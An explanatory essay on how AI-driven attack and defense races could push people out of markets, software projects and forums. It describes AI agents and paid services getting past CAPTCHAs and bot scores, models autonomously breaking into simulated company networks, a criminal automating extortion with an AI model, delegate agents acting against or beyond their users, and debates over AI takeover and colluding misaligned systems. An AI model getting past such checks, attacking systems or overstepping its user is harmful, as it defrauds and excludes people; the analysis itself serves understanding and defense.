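# How advanced AI could push people out of markets, software and online life

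## What the argument says and what its terms mean

Some writers on AI expect ordinary people to lose their place in markets, software projects and online communities as AI systems multiply there. Spammers, fraudsters and fast traders use AI to gain at other people's expense, their targets defend themselves with AI, and the people caught between the two can't keep up, can't get in, or can only watch. This can happen even if no AI system has the goal of displacing people. The worry draws on computer security, economics and research on online platforms. It is related to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as these depend less on people.

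An invented example shows how this could happen to someone nobody is targeting. A few years into the world the argument predicts, Ines sells hand-printed tea towels through an online marketplace. Overnight, an AI system running a rival shop has copied her best-selling pattern and cut its price eleven times. The marketplace has also frozen her payouts until she films her face again, because fraudsters keep opening shops with generated faces. At lunch she applies to join a forum about old printing presses. Its volunteer moderator gets hundreds of well-written applications a day, nearly all from machines, and no longer reads the ones from strangers. In the evening she finds a bug in the free program that prints her labels and submits a four-line fix. A filter rejects it before anyone reads it because her account has no history with the project. Before bed she hands the shop over to her own AI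 system, and by morning it has signed her up for a year of cotton from a supplier she would never have picked.

### The six premises

1. AI makes attacks cheap, fast and numerous.
2. Targets answer with automated defense, and each side's gains push the other to automate further.
3. Those defenses bar or burden people they cannot tell from attackers.
4. People who do get in lose to machines on speed, volume or price.
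5. AI systems that act on people's behalf do not give back what people have lost.
6. The losses feed on themselves, so they spread and become hard to reverse.

"Attack" has a wide meaning in this list. Offensive AI is any AI that someone uses to gain at others' expense, whether by intrusion, fraud, spam, manipulation or exploiting slower traders. Defensive AI detects, blocks, filters or outmatches it. So a flood of fake job applications counts as an attack, and software that rejects applications as a defense.

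Premises 1 to 3 (cheap attacks, automated defense, and filters that catch the wrong people) together explain how people get shut out. Premise 4 doesn't depend on them, because machines could beat people on price even if there were no attackers. Showing that defenders will win the security race therefore answers only half of the argument. Premise 5, about AI helpers, answers the objection that a capable AI for everyone might put things right. Premise 6 says that losses lead to further losses. Without it, the argument describes only separate problems, some of them serious, that people could fix one at a time.

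The argument depends on what AI agents can do. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as browsing, buying or coding, with little human direction. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *My agents are working. Are yours?* how he set several agents to work before a hike. While he walked, they read thousands of research papers, double-checked their work and wrote reports. In February 2026, Axios' *The bot population bomb* described Gas Town, a system for running dozens of coding agents that monitor one another, and judged that agents could do little in the physical world but plenty on the internet. Clark (2026) reports in *Into the mist* that Anthropic had to redesign a timed hiring test because its own model matched the best applicants, though people still won when they had unlimited time. Stronger models have come out since. According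 to Porcelli (2026) in *Clear Human Web*, programs now pass one common type of puzzle that websites use to tell people from machines, in no more attempts than a person needs. Agents still fail where a site requires a realistic trail of actions, but solvers that adapt have caught up with each new defense within months.

### Who holds which part

No single text seems to contain all six premises. The argument above combines the work of several writers, most of whom hold only part of it. Axios' *The web's bot-versus-bot future* comes closest. It describes an arms race, familiar from electronic trading and computer security, spreading to shopping, job applications, dating apps and customer service. In its account, sellers' software changes prices faster than buyers can follow, buyers get their own software, and people end up largely uninvolved. The only remedy it offers is more bots. It doesn't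 discuss people whom defenses block by mistake or explain why the damage would last.

The other near miss is *the agentic clusterfuck*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. In its scenario, agents earn enough online to pay for their own computing, and people launch them in huge numbers. Scams and ransomware follow, anyone without the latest defenses stays exposed, and the open internet may become unusable. The post puts about a 35% chance on something vaguely like this within a few years. One commenter objected that such agents would never cover their costs, because companies can run the same models more cheaply. That seems right for agents that must fund themselves, but it doesn't apply to agents that a propagandist or a hostile state is willing to pay for.

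The remaining pieces have less in common. Lars Doucet's essay *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off* explains most clearly how little effort attacks now take. Spammers used to have to choose between sending the same message a million times, which made it easy to spot, and writing a few good ones by hand. With chatbots, they can send huge numbers of good messages that are all different. Schneier writes in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* that courts, journals, lawmakers and employers all relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received, and that their staff can no longer keep up. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions for a while and reopened when its editors thought they could separate human stories from generated ones. Schneier and Sanders (2026) concede in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that no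 one knows how long that will work.

People who screen out AI accounts worry about rejecting real people. In *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer who helps run a small social media server and writes as Aphyr, describes a membership application that was fluent, specific and on topic. He strongly suspects that a marketing campaign's language model wrote it. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Kingsbury says he has no idea how to run a forum under these conditions, knowing that each wrong rejection cuts a real person off from a community.

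The doubts about AI helpers mostly concern inequality between them. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that the weaker party's agent may get the worse deal, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that less capable agents lose to stronger ones in predictable ways. The same paper also holds that agents could do a great deal to reduce the power that online platforms now have over their users, which is probably the best reason to doubt premise 5. Helpers may also affect bystanders. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant that served one person while another person shared the space. The share of generated settings in which the bystander lost power ranged from 27%, when the assistant tried to maximize its user's power to act, to 96%, when it inferred its user's goal and pursued it. These are small artificial worlds,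 so the figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real ones, but they do show that a loyal helper can leave someone else worse off. Clark expects people to send AI "emissaries" into online spaces they can't follow, and thinks it will take very hard work to be confident that the emissaries stay loyal to them.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) sets out to formalize several theories in which the losses could pass a point of no return. According to these theories, the skills, institutions and political standing that people would need to take decisions back may no longer exist beyond that point. Moon and Boudreaux add that there are no widely accepted measures of the erosion, so nobody can currently say how near that point is, if there is one.

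### Displacement, exclusion and loss of agency

The argument predicts three losses, and they call for different remedies, so it is worth being fussy about the words.

- **Displacement:** a person may still take part but loses to machines so regularly that taking part no longer pays.
- **Exclusion:** a rule or filter bars a person, or burdens them until they give up.
- **Loss of agency:** a person is still present or still has a representative, but no longer decides what happens in their name.

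Capture-the-flag contests, in which players compete to solve computer-security puzzles, offer a fairly pure case of displacement. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that because the organizers of DiceCTF 2026 had no policy on AI, competing seriously required using it. Players who preferred to work unaided could still sign up, but they had little hope of placing well.

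A shopkeeper undercut by an AI-run rival is in the same position. Under the definition, he is displaced only if his losses are regular enough that he would do better to close, so one bad season doesn't count. The definition also leaves open whether anyone has wronged him, since his former customers are paying less and may be pleased. It is unclear what could protect him. *Creative destruction* (2026), an experiment in which human producers competed with AI, leaves open the possibility that familiarity between a maker and a customer might help human producers more than a label disclosing how much AI went into the product. If the marketplace's fraud filter hides the shopkeeper's listings, however, he is excluded rather than displaced, and even having the lowest prices in town won't help him.

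A blind user who fails a face scan because she can't line her face up with the camera has been excluded. Her case is also a wrongful block, meaning that a filter built for machines or attackers has stopped a legitimate person. If the site's alternative is to mail in copies of her documents and wait three weeks, most people would give up, and the definition counts that as exclusion too. Burdens that don't look like security can also exclude people. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) points out that charging a small fee keeps away bots, but also anyone who lacks spare income or a way to pay online. In *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, Kingsbury (writing as Aphyr) expects companies to push customers toward chatbots until reaching a human becomes a chore. A customer who abandons a valid claim because of this has also been excluded.

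The investor is a harder case. Her delegate (an AI agent that acts for a particular person) has traded for her all year without her checking on it once. No filter stops her, and she isn't losing to machines, since one of them has made her money. Delegating can't be enough to count as losing agency, because savers have handed such decisions to fund managers for generations. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that a person can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. An investor who chose the aim and the limits, and who could change both tomorrow, still makes the main decision even though she has delegated the smaller ones. She loses agency when she can no longer find out what the delegate is doing, or can't change it in time to matter.

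She could still trade by hand if she had to, but that makes no difference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats disempowerment in a given situation as a matter of outcomes, not capacities. One of its examples is a person who sincerely wants to protect a forest but is short of time and asks an AI to draft their public comment. They can still write as well as before, but the comment may no longer be theirs.

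Someone who closes her accounts and is happier for it may still have been displaced. If she could have stayed on decent terms, she has lost nothing that the argument is about. One test is whether she would come back if the machines went away. If she would, they drove her out, but if she would still stay away, she chose freely. Her happiness is weak evidence of a free choice, because people learn to stop wanting what they can't have. It also matters what she gives up by leaving. Losing a photo app is less serious than losing the only site where local landlords advertise.

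People who leave freely can still hurt those who stay. Doucet explains this with the economics of used cars. A seller who can't prove that his car is good can't get a good car's price, so he keeps it, which raises the share of bad cars on the market and lowers the price again. Economists call it adverse selection when good participants leave because others can't tell them from bad ones. Similarly, each real person who quits a forum makes the next stranger there a little more likely to be a bot. Doucet expects many of the leavers to end up in invitation-only private groups. That may well be an improvement for someone whose friends are already inside, but Ines, who knows nobody with a printing press, would have no one to invite her.

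### Disempowerment, takeover and job loss

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, classifies disempowerment differently, into three kinds. *Domination* is having illegitimate power over someone, where power means the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over the team but doesn't dominate the players, because they consent to it and it is used for their good. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning in it. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's collective influence over the shape of civilization.

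These losses are much larger than Ines's. Being shut out by one forum doesn't incapacitate her, but being shut out by every forum, shop and employer might, so enough displacement and exclusion lead toward incapacitation. Loss of agency leads toward disenfranchisement when it affects enough people and enough decisions. Domination fits less well. A marketplace that can freeze her income without appeal arguably dominates her, but the marketplace is a company, and the people who run it hold the power.

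Bales also distinguishes power *over* others from power *to* do things, which makes the argument harder to prove. Illegitimate power over others always leaves someone worse off, but power to do things need not. A researcher who cures cancer benefits, for example, and so do the patients. The argument must therefore show both that AI systems keep getting better at selling, writing and coding and that someone runs short of something as a result. In Ines's day, the scarce things are buyers' attention, a moderator's patience and the evenings of whoever maintains the label program, and machines can use up all of them. If nothing is scarce, a more capable machine may not make her worse off.

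Bales uses "AI takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power, and he finds that its most radical outcomes depend on very strong assumptions, such as systems having goals that span long periods and large scales. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, also relies on the premise that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, will try to disempower humanity. The six premises don't depend on any such assumption. Every system in Ines's day could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Chin and colleagues allow for this, arguing that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Bales also allows for it in his footnotes, where he says that many systems with modest needs might together strip people of what they require, as locusts strip a field. He leaves this possibility for another paper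 because it is complex, so the most careful philosophical treatment of disempowerment neither supports this route nor rules it out.

Ordinary job loss overlaps with the argument at premise 4 but otherwise has a different cause. A firm that replaces a clerk with software does it to save money, and nobody has to attack or defend anything. The clerk loses a wage, and governments have partial remedies for that, such as retraining and unemployment benefit. Ines may need those too if her shop fails, but they wouldn't restore her unpaid conversations about printing presses or her unpaid work fixing the label program, and no benefit office could get her application read.

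## Why AI attack and AI defense drive each other on

The first two premises describe an arms race between cheap attacks and automated defenses. Who is ahead depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to counter each dollar spent on attack. For example, offense has the advantage if it takes ten dollars of filtering to stop one dollar of spam, but defense has it if a one-cent check is enough.

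Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may depend on the kind of attack. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) judge that attackers currently have a moderate advantage in computer security, but that the balance is unclear for attempts to manipulate individuals. They describe these ratings as speculative.

### What moves the balance

Attacking gets easier as the number of targets grows, because a defender must secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one. Barten and Martin call this the many-to-one problem. A company with 3,000 employees, for example, has to keep every one of them from clicking on a malicious link.

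Defenders also need to fix flaws quickly, because attackers hear about them too. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that defenders can no longer count on having time to install a fix after a flaw becomes public. They cite researchers who used public information to reproduce hundreds of known flaws quickly and easily. A small business that updates its software once a month was probably never very safe, but it is in more danger if attacks can begin within an hour of the announcement.

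It also matters who has the better models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker can't monitor them or cut them off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found that recent open-weight models do about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare using the strongest closed models, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and that time has shrunk. AI companies can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use a new model, but someone then has to decide who counts as a defender.

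Each of these factors can help both attackers and defenders. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* points out that a model that finds flaws efficiently is useful both to developers who want to fix them and to criminals who want to use them. The last factor, the cost of each attempt, also works both ways, because AI makes checking a message cheaper too. But one effect of cheaper attempts matters a great deal to people like Ines, the tea-towel seller.

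### Why people with little to steal become targets

Suppose, using invented figures, that one scam attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If a scammer spends $10 on each attempt, perhaps because someone has to research the victim and write a convincing letter, each success costs $10,000. The scam is then profitable only if victims lose more than $10,000. If AI does the research and writing for 10 cents, each success costs $100, and the scam becomes profitable against nearly anyone with a bank account. In general, a scam is profitable when the amount stolen is more than the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

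| Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Smallest theft that pays |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 cents | 1 in 1,000 | $100 |
| 10 cents | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 cents | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |

At the old price, scammers had no reason to target people with only $500 to lose, because each attempt cost $10 and brought in 50 cents on average. At the new price, an attempt costs 10 cents and still brings in 50 cents. A million attempts would cost $100,000 and take $500 each from 1,000 people, leaving a profit of $400,000. These people used to be safe because scamming them was unprofitable, and they may never have needed any other protection.

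As the last row of the table shows, defenders would have to stop 99 of every 100 scams that now succeed to bring the threshold back to $10,000. This calculation is incomplete, because scammers also have to move the money and avoid arrest, and people grow warier as scams multiply, which lowers the chance of success. But if people stop answering strangers because most of them are scammers, honest strangers can't reach them either.

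The same arithmetic explains why attackers remove human steps. A worker who earns $20 an hour costs 10 cents every 18 seconds, so a scammer who has a person look at each message for half a minute more than doubles the cost of an attempt. Defenders have the same problem. If the volunteer moderator of the printing-press forum gets 300 applications a day and spends two minutes on each, he needs ten hours a day. He can let everyone in, let no strangers in, or have software read the applications.

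There are signs that attackers are already removing people from their operations. In 2025, Ukrainian officials reported on LameHug, early malware that used a language model. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug*, Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the American research organization MITRE, described it as fairly primitive because human operators had still scripted all of its control. He expected later attacks to leave more decisions to AI, so that operators could set the strategy for many targets at once. Schneier and his co-authors recount that Anthropic soon reported such a case. In August 2025, it said a criminal had used its Claude model to automate an extortion campaign, including working out how much money to demand.

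Defenders are under similar pressure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now urges organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A team that needs a manager to sign off on each fix will struggle to move that fast over a weekend. The NCSC is also planning a national system, Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would look for weaknesses and threats at machine speed. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes automated repair as the next stage. Schneier and his co-authors go further and imagine organizations whose agents repair other companies' software without waiting for the vendor. They note that it isn't clear who would be liable if such a repair broke something.

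Both sides therefore have reason to automate, as premise 2 claims, but it is less clear that they drive each other's abilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks skill at attacking is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If that is right, attackers would keep getting better tools even if defenders stopped improving, because AI companies build better models for other reasons. The race makes each side put those models to use sooner. This slightly weakens premise 2 as a description of a spiral, but it isn't reassuring, since a truce between attackers and defenders wouldn't stop the tools from improving.

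### What tests of cyberattack have found

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from tests in which AI agents try to break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported results from The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model.

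AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, the NCSC helped review its security design, and nobody deliberately left a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so without human help.

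Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

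The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and automated protection was running but no people or AI agents were there to respond to an intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users, and didn't rely on cloud services as most companies now do. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also said, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

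Even allowing generously for all this, $168 per attempt is not much money. If only one attempt in 100 worked against real companies, each success would cost the attacker $16,800, and even a fairly small firm might pay that much to get its files back. Such firms have so far had some of the same protection as the people with $500, because skilled intruders had more worthwhile targets.

A test on real software and hardware had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges at four levels. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. Some targets are therefore still out of reach, but that may not last, because models can complete increasingly long cyber tasks. AISI estimates the length of the longest tasks they can complete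 reliably, measured by the time human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months.

Outside the laboratory, AI is finding many software flaws. Schneier and his co-authors write that by June 2025 the AI company XBOW had submitted over 1,000 new flaws in a few months, and NCSC New Zealand reports that Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious ones. It is hard to say which side gains from this. If attackers kept exploiting the same share of flaws as the total grew much larger, they would exploit many more. But defenders also learn about each flaw that someone reports.

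However, finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and AI may speed up finding flaws more than repairing them, especially where repairs depend on volunteers working in their spare time. That would put defenders under the pressure that premise 2 describes, and if machines find thousands of flaws, people will want machines to fix them too.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may be because victims are looking harder for signs of AI. In the same period, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, left some services offline for at least a week. The prime minister called it "AI-enabled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The phrase could cover anything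 from an AI agent working alone to a criminal who asked a chatbot for help with code.

Together, these findings are good evidence that AI has made break-ins cheaper and faster. They don't cover scams or spam, which don't need a software flaw.

### The case that defense wins

Some people who accept all of this expect defenders to have the advantage in the end. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the case most fully in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering a widely read scenario in which a superhuman AI overpowers everyone else. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defenses about where they are today.

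On software, he argues that attackers gain from an AI bug finder only while defenders lack one. Once good bug finders are openly available, developers have the advantage of moving first. They can run one on their own code before releasing it, so an attacker who runs the same tool afterwards finds nothing. He expects some bugs to survive, either because people's intentions are hard to pin down or because the bugs are in parts of a program where security isn't critical. He thinks neither kind would let an intruder take over the systems that people's lives depend on. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts. Part of his evidence is a trend in bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, which is weak support.

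Officials who work on defense make the same point more modestly. Chichester, a British official, said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that government teams now find flaws that would once have taken them weeks or months to find, and can do so before an adversary does. Defenders also often have more money and staff than attackers, and they can work openly with the police and each other.

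To counter manipulation and fraud, Buterin wants individuals to have an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interests, so that anyone facing a superhuman persuader has a helper that is only slightly less capable. He mentions a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams on the user's phone. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", which means making targets harder to hurt and relying less on a central power that watches everyone for signs of trouble.

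Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario Buterin was answering, agrees that armor is preferable where it is possible. But in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots encouraged, and why nobody had built it beforehand. This objection seems stronger than the one about murder, because Buterin describes where things could settle once everyone has good tools, and people who lose money or accounts before then won't get them back.

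Barten and Martin add that the law restricts defenders more than attackers. An attacker can break into other people's servers, spend stolen money and operate from any country. A security company has few legal options outside its clients' own systems, and a police AI could act only after a crime and only within its own territory. They concede that defenders have lawful advantages that attackers lack, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. They also propose what they call the single domain theorem, which holds that if offense wins in even one domain that is enough for a takeover, the whole defense fails. Calling this a theorem overstates it, since it follows almost directly from the meaning of "enough". The same reasoning applies to ordinary fraud, though that is far from their subject, because Ines could have perfect protection on her email and still lose her savings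 to a scam over the phone.

Buterin thinks it helps if many parties have powerful AI rather than one, because defense is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets very far ahead. Abram Demski, replying to Kokotajlo, concluded that Buterin's plan needs many more independent AI powers than the scenario contains, because otherwise the defensive tools would come from the systems they are supposed to guard against. Lukas Finnveden replied that several misaligned superintelligences might well join forces against humanity. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too far behind for a defender, while Tom Davidson thought it would be fine because physical infrastructure takes many years to build.

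Barten and Martin end up uncertain. They conclude that a world with many AI powers might be in danger even if every developer knew how to make AI do what its owner intends, because some owners would intend harm. That seems the safest of these conclusions for scams and spam, which don't require superintelligence, because many people would already use an obedient AI to steal money.

### If defense does win

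Suppose Buterin is right about software, and developers catch nearly every flaw before release. Ines and almost everyone else would be better off, and fixing the flaws wouldn't turn any legitimate person away.

But the machines that flood the printing-press forum fill in the application form, as she did, rather than exploiting a flaw. The moderator can't make the form work only for sincere people, so he has to judge who is applying, and he or his software will sometimes be wrong. The strongest part of the case for defense is therefore about break-ins, while the argument about exclusion is mostly about people and machines that seek access in the ordinary way.

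Buterin's personal helpers fall somewhere in between. A helper that warns its owner about a suspicious link excludes nobody, but one that hides messages from unknown senders will also hide Ines's first message to a new supplier. If everyone has such a helper, it becomes hard to contact people who don't already know you. The NCSC recommends putting systems behind identity checks and taking old ones offline if nobody can monitor or repair them. This is sensible for a company's payroll, but in a public service it can also exclude people who can't pass the check or still depend on the old system.

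The offense-defense balance leaves out losses to people blocked by mistake, because it counts only what attackers and defenders spend. Suppose a marketplace takes a 5% commission, and its fraud filter mistakenly freezes Ines's shop in a week when she would have sold $400 worth of towels. The marketplace loses $20 in commission, while Ines loses $400 in sales. If the same filter keeps out a fraudster who would have cost the marketplace thousands of dollars in refunds, it saves the marketplace far more than the lost commission, and defense is winning by the usual measure.

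This argument could be refuted, even though it predicts harm whether offense or defense wins. If defenders relied mainly on repaired software and on warnings that leave the choice to the user, premises 1 and 2 could both be true and hardly anyone would be shut out. Whether defenders do so will depend partly on who pays for the mistakes. A marketplace that loses only $20 has very little reason to check carefully before freezing Ines's shop, but it would have more reason if it had to repay her $400.

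## How defenses shut out the people they protect

Premise 3 is that defenses bar or burden people they can't tell from attackers. Ines's frozen shop is an example, but every filter makes some mistakes, so one case proves little. The premise matters only if wrongful blocks become common as attacks multiply. We have good reason to expect that even if filters get no worse.

### Why more bots mean more blocked people

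Many filters give each visitor a score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, runs in the background of a web page and scores every visit from 0 to 1, with higher scores for visits that look more trustworthy. The site chooses a threshold, 0.5 by default, and turns away visitors who score below it or sends them to a further check. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for four common bot defenses on the front pages of about 350,000 popular sites. They found at least one on 35,786 sites, two-thirds of which used reCAPTCHA v3. Raising the threshold stops more bots but also blocks more people. If the scores of bots and people overlap, any threshold will let in some bots, block some people, or both.

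Suppose a filter stops 99% of bots and wrongly blocks 1% of people. A site gets a million sign-ups, and 10% of them are bots. The filter lets in 1,000 of the 100,000 bots and 891,000 of the 900,000 people. About 0.11% of the new members are then bots, a rate most sites would welcome.

Now suppose that bots make up 90% of the million. The same filter lets in 9,000 bots and 99,000 people, so one new member in twelve is a bot. To get the share of bots back down to 0.11%, the site has to stop about 99.99% of them, admitting only about 100 of the 900,000. It can do this by raising the threshold, but that also rejects more people.

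How many more people the filter blocks depends on how the scores are spread. If each group's scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and both curves are equally wide, the original filter's error rates fix the distance between the two averages. Its threshold is 2.326 standard deviations above the bots' average and 2.326 below the people's, so the averages are about 4.653 apart. To stop 99.99% of bots, the threshold has to be 3.719 above the bots' average, which is only 0.934 below the people's. The share of people blocked is then Φ(3.719 − 4.653) = Φ(−0.934), or about 17.5%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

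| Sign-ups | Filter | Bots stopped | People blocked | Bots among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% bots | Original | 99% | 1% | 0.11% |
| 90% bots | Unchanged | 99% | 1% | 8.3% |
| 90% bots | Stricter threshold | 99.99% | 17.5% | 0.11% |
| 90% bots | Better detector | 99.99% | 1% | 0.09% |

If the site still had 900,000 real applicants and the number of bots had grown to 8.1 million, the percentages would be the same. The number of people blocked would rise from 9,000 to about 157,500.

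The 17.5% shouldn't be taken as a forecast. It depends on the far ends of the two curves, where real scores rarely follow a neat formula. It also depends on the site keeping its old standard; a site that accepted 1% bots would block only about 6% of people. And it leaves out appeals, which would let in some of the blocked people, though the bots could appeal too, and there are far more of them.

Better detection would help considerably. In the table's last row, wrongful blocks stay at 1% because the averages are about 6.05 standard deviations apart, 30% further than before. But if bots became more like people and the gap shrank by one standard deviation, the site would have to block about 59% of people to stay as clean as before. The outcome therefore depends on whether detectors improve faster than bots become harder to tell from people.

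Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap to shrink and call the result a "false positive trap". They argue that human spam is fairly random, so much of it cancels out or is easy to filter, but that millions of AI agents built on the same few models all find the same weak points in a platform's ranking system. These agents produce fake trends and reviews that look like signs of quality. A platform that tried to remove this by judging behavior would have to ban real people whose behavior is average. On this account, the many people who write ordinary reviews and comments are at risk.

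Catalini and his co-authors model a platform's value as depending on ρN, where N is all the activity on the platform and ρ is the share that the platform can confirm as genuine. Bots can raise N almost for free, but if ρ falls fast enough, the added activity makes the platform worth less. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often platforms ban real people.

Some automated visitors are also customers. PYMNTS's *Bots Run the Internet. Now Someone Has to Run Them* (2026) reports that automated systems make 57.4% of web requests, according to the network company Cloudflare. A request is only a page load, so this doesn't mean that most sign-ups are bots. The article also cites a finding by HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, that only half a percentage point separates legitimate from malicious automation on its platform. The article doesn't explain what the half point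 measures, and the company benefits if customers think the problem is hard. The examples are more convincing. Rapid browsing, automatic form-filling and fast checkout used to suggest an attack, but shopping agents now normally behave this way. If someone sends an agent to buy train tickets, the site may mistake it for an attacker and block it.

### Puzzles and behavior scores

The oldest of these defenses is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It burdens everyone a little. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and found that the slowest types weren't always the most disliked. Solving a puzzle on its own may also differ from solving one while opening an account. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of Google's older puzzle system, reCAPTCHA v2, found that people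 were 35% slower on their first attempt at the "I'm not a robot" checkbox than on their tenth, and that students of technical subjects were slightly faster than others. These differences are small, but they disadvantage people who are less used to computers.

CAPTCHAs put little burden on attackers, who can pay commercial services to solve them. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of these services. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in all 100 trials, and the six that handled Cloudflare's Turnstile, a check that needs at most a click, always passed that too. The services charged between 10 cents and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs. At the highest price, solving one adds half a cent to a scam attempt that already costs 10 cents.

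Harder CAPTCHAs can hold off AI agents for a while. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, which they had to solve by operating a web page. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of them on uncluttered pages. The researchers also checked whether the agents' clicks and drags were a sensible way to reach the answer. On the eight kinds of puzzle where this was possible, the check lowered the same agent's score from 88% to 24%, and no agent scored above 45%. This defense may not last, just as earlier ones didn't. Checking movements could also wrongly block more people, such as those who have a tremor or use only a keyboard, because their input looks unusual too.

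Scoring the whole visit works better against the solving services, which got past reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time on average. The best of them succeeded 63% of the time. In tests of agents that run their own browser, Ousat and colleagues found that the result depended on the Google account and changed little from one agent to another. An agent whose browser was signed in to a long-used account got in on at least 18 of 20 tries, with scores from 0.7 to 1.0 when it succeeded. With a brand-new account, the score was 0.1 and the agent never got in.

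This is worse than the overlapping bell curves in the example. The scores separated old accounts from new ones, and a machine with an old account scored as well as a real user, so raising the threshold can't fix the problem. Ousat and colleagues think the problem is built in, because a site can only rely on signals that ordinary people have, and attackers can obtain any signal that common.

They tested agents, not people, so their results don't show how many real visitors score 0.1. Those visitors might include people with no history to show, such as a teenager with a first account, a refugee with a new phone, or anyone who clears their browser every night for privacy. Porcelli notes that sites most often challenge people who share a network address with others, above all users of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The filter that rejected Ines's four-line fix worked in much the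 same way, rejecting it because she had no record, even though it had no evidence against her.

### Document, face and age checks

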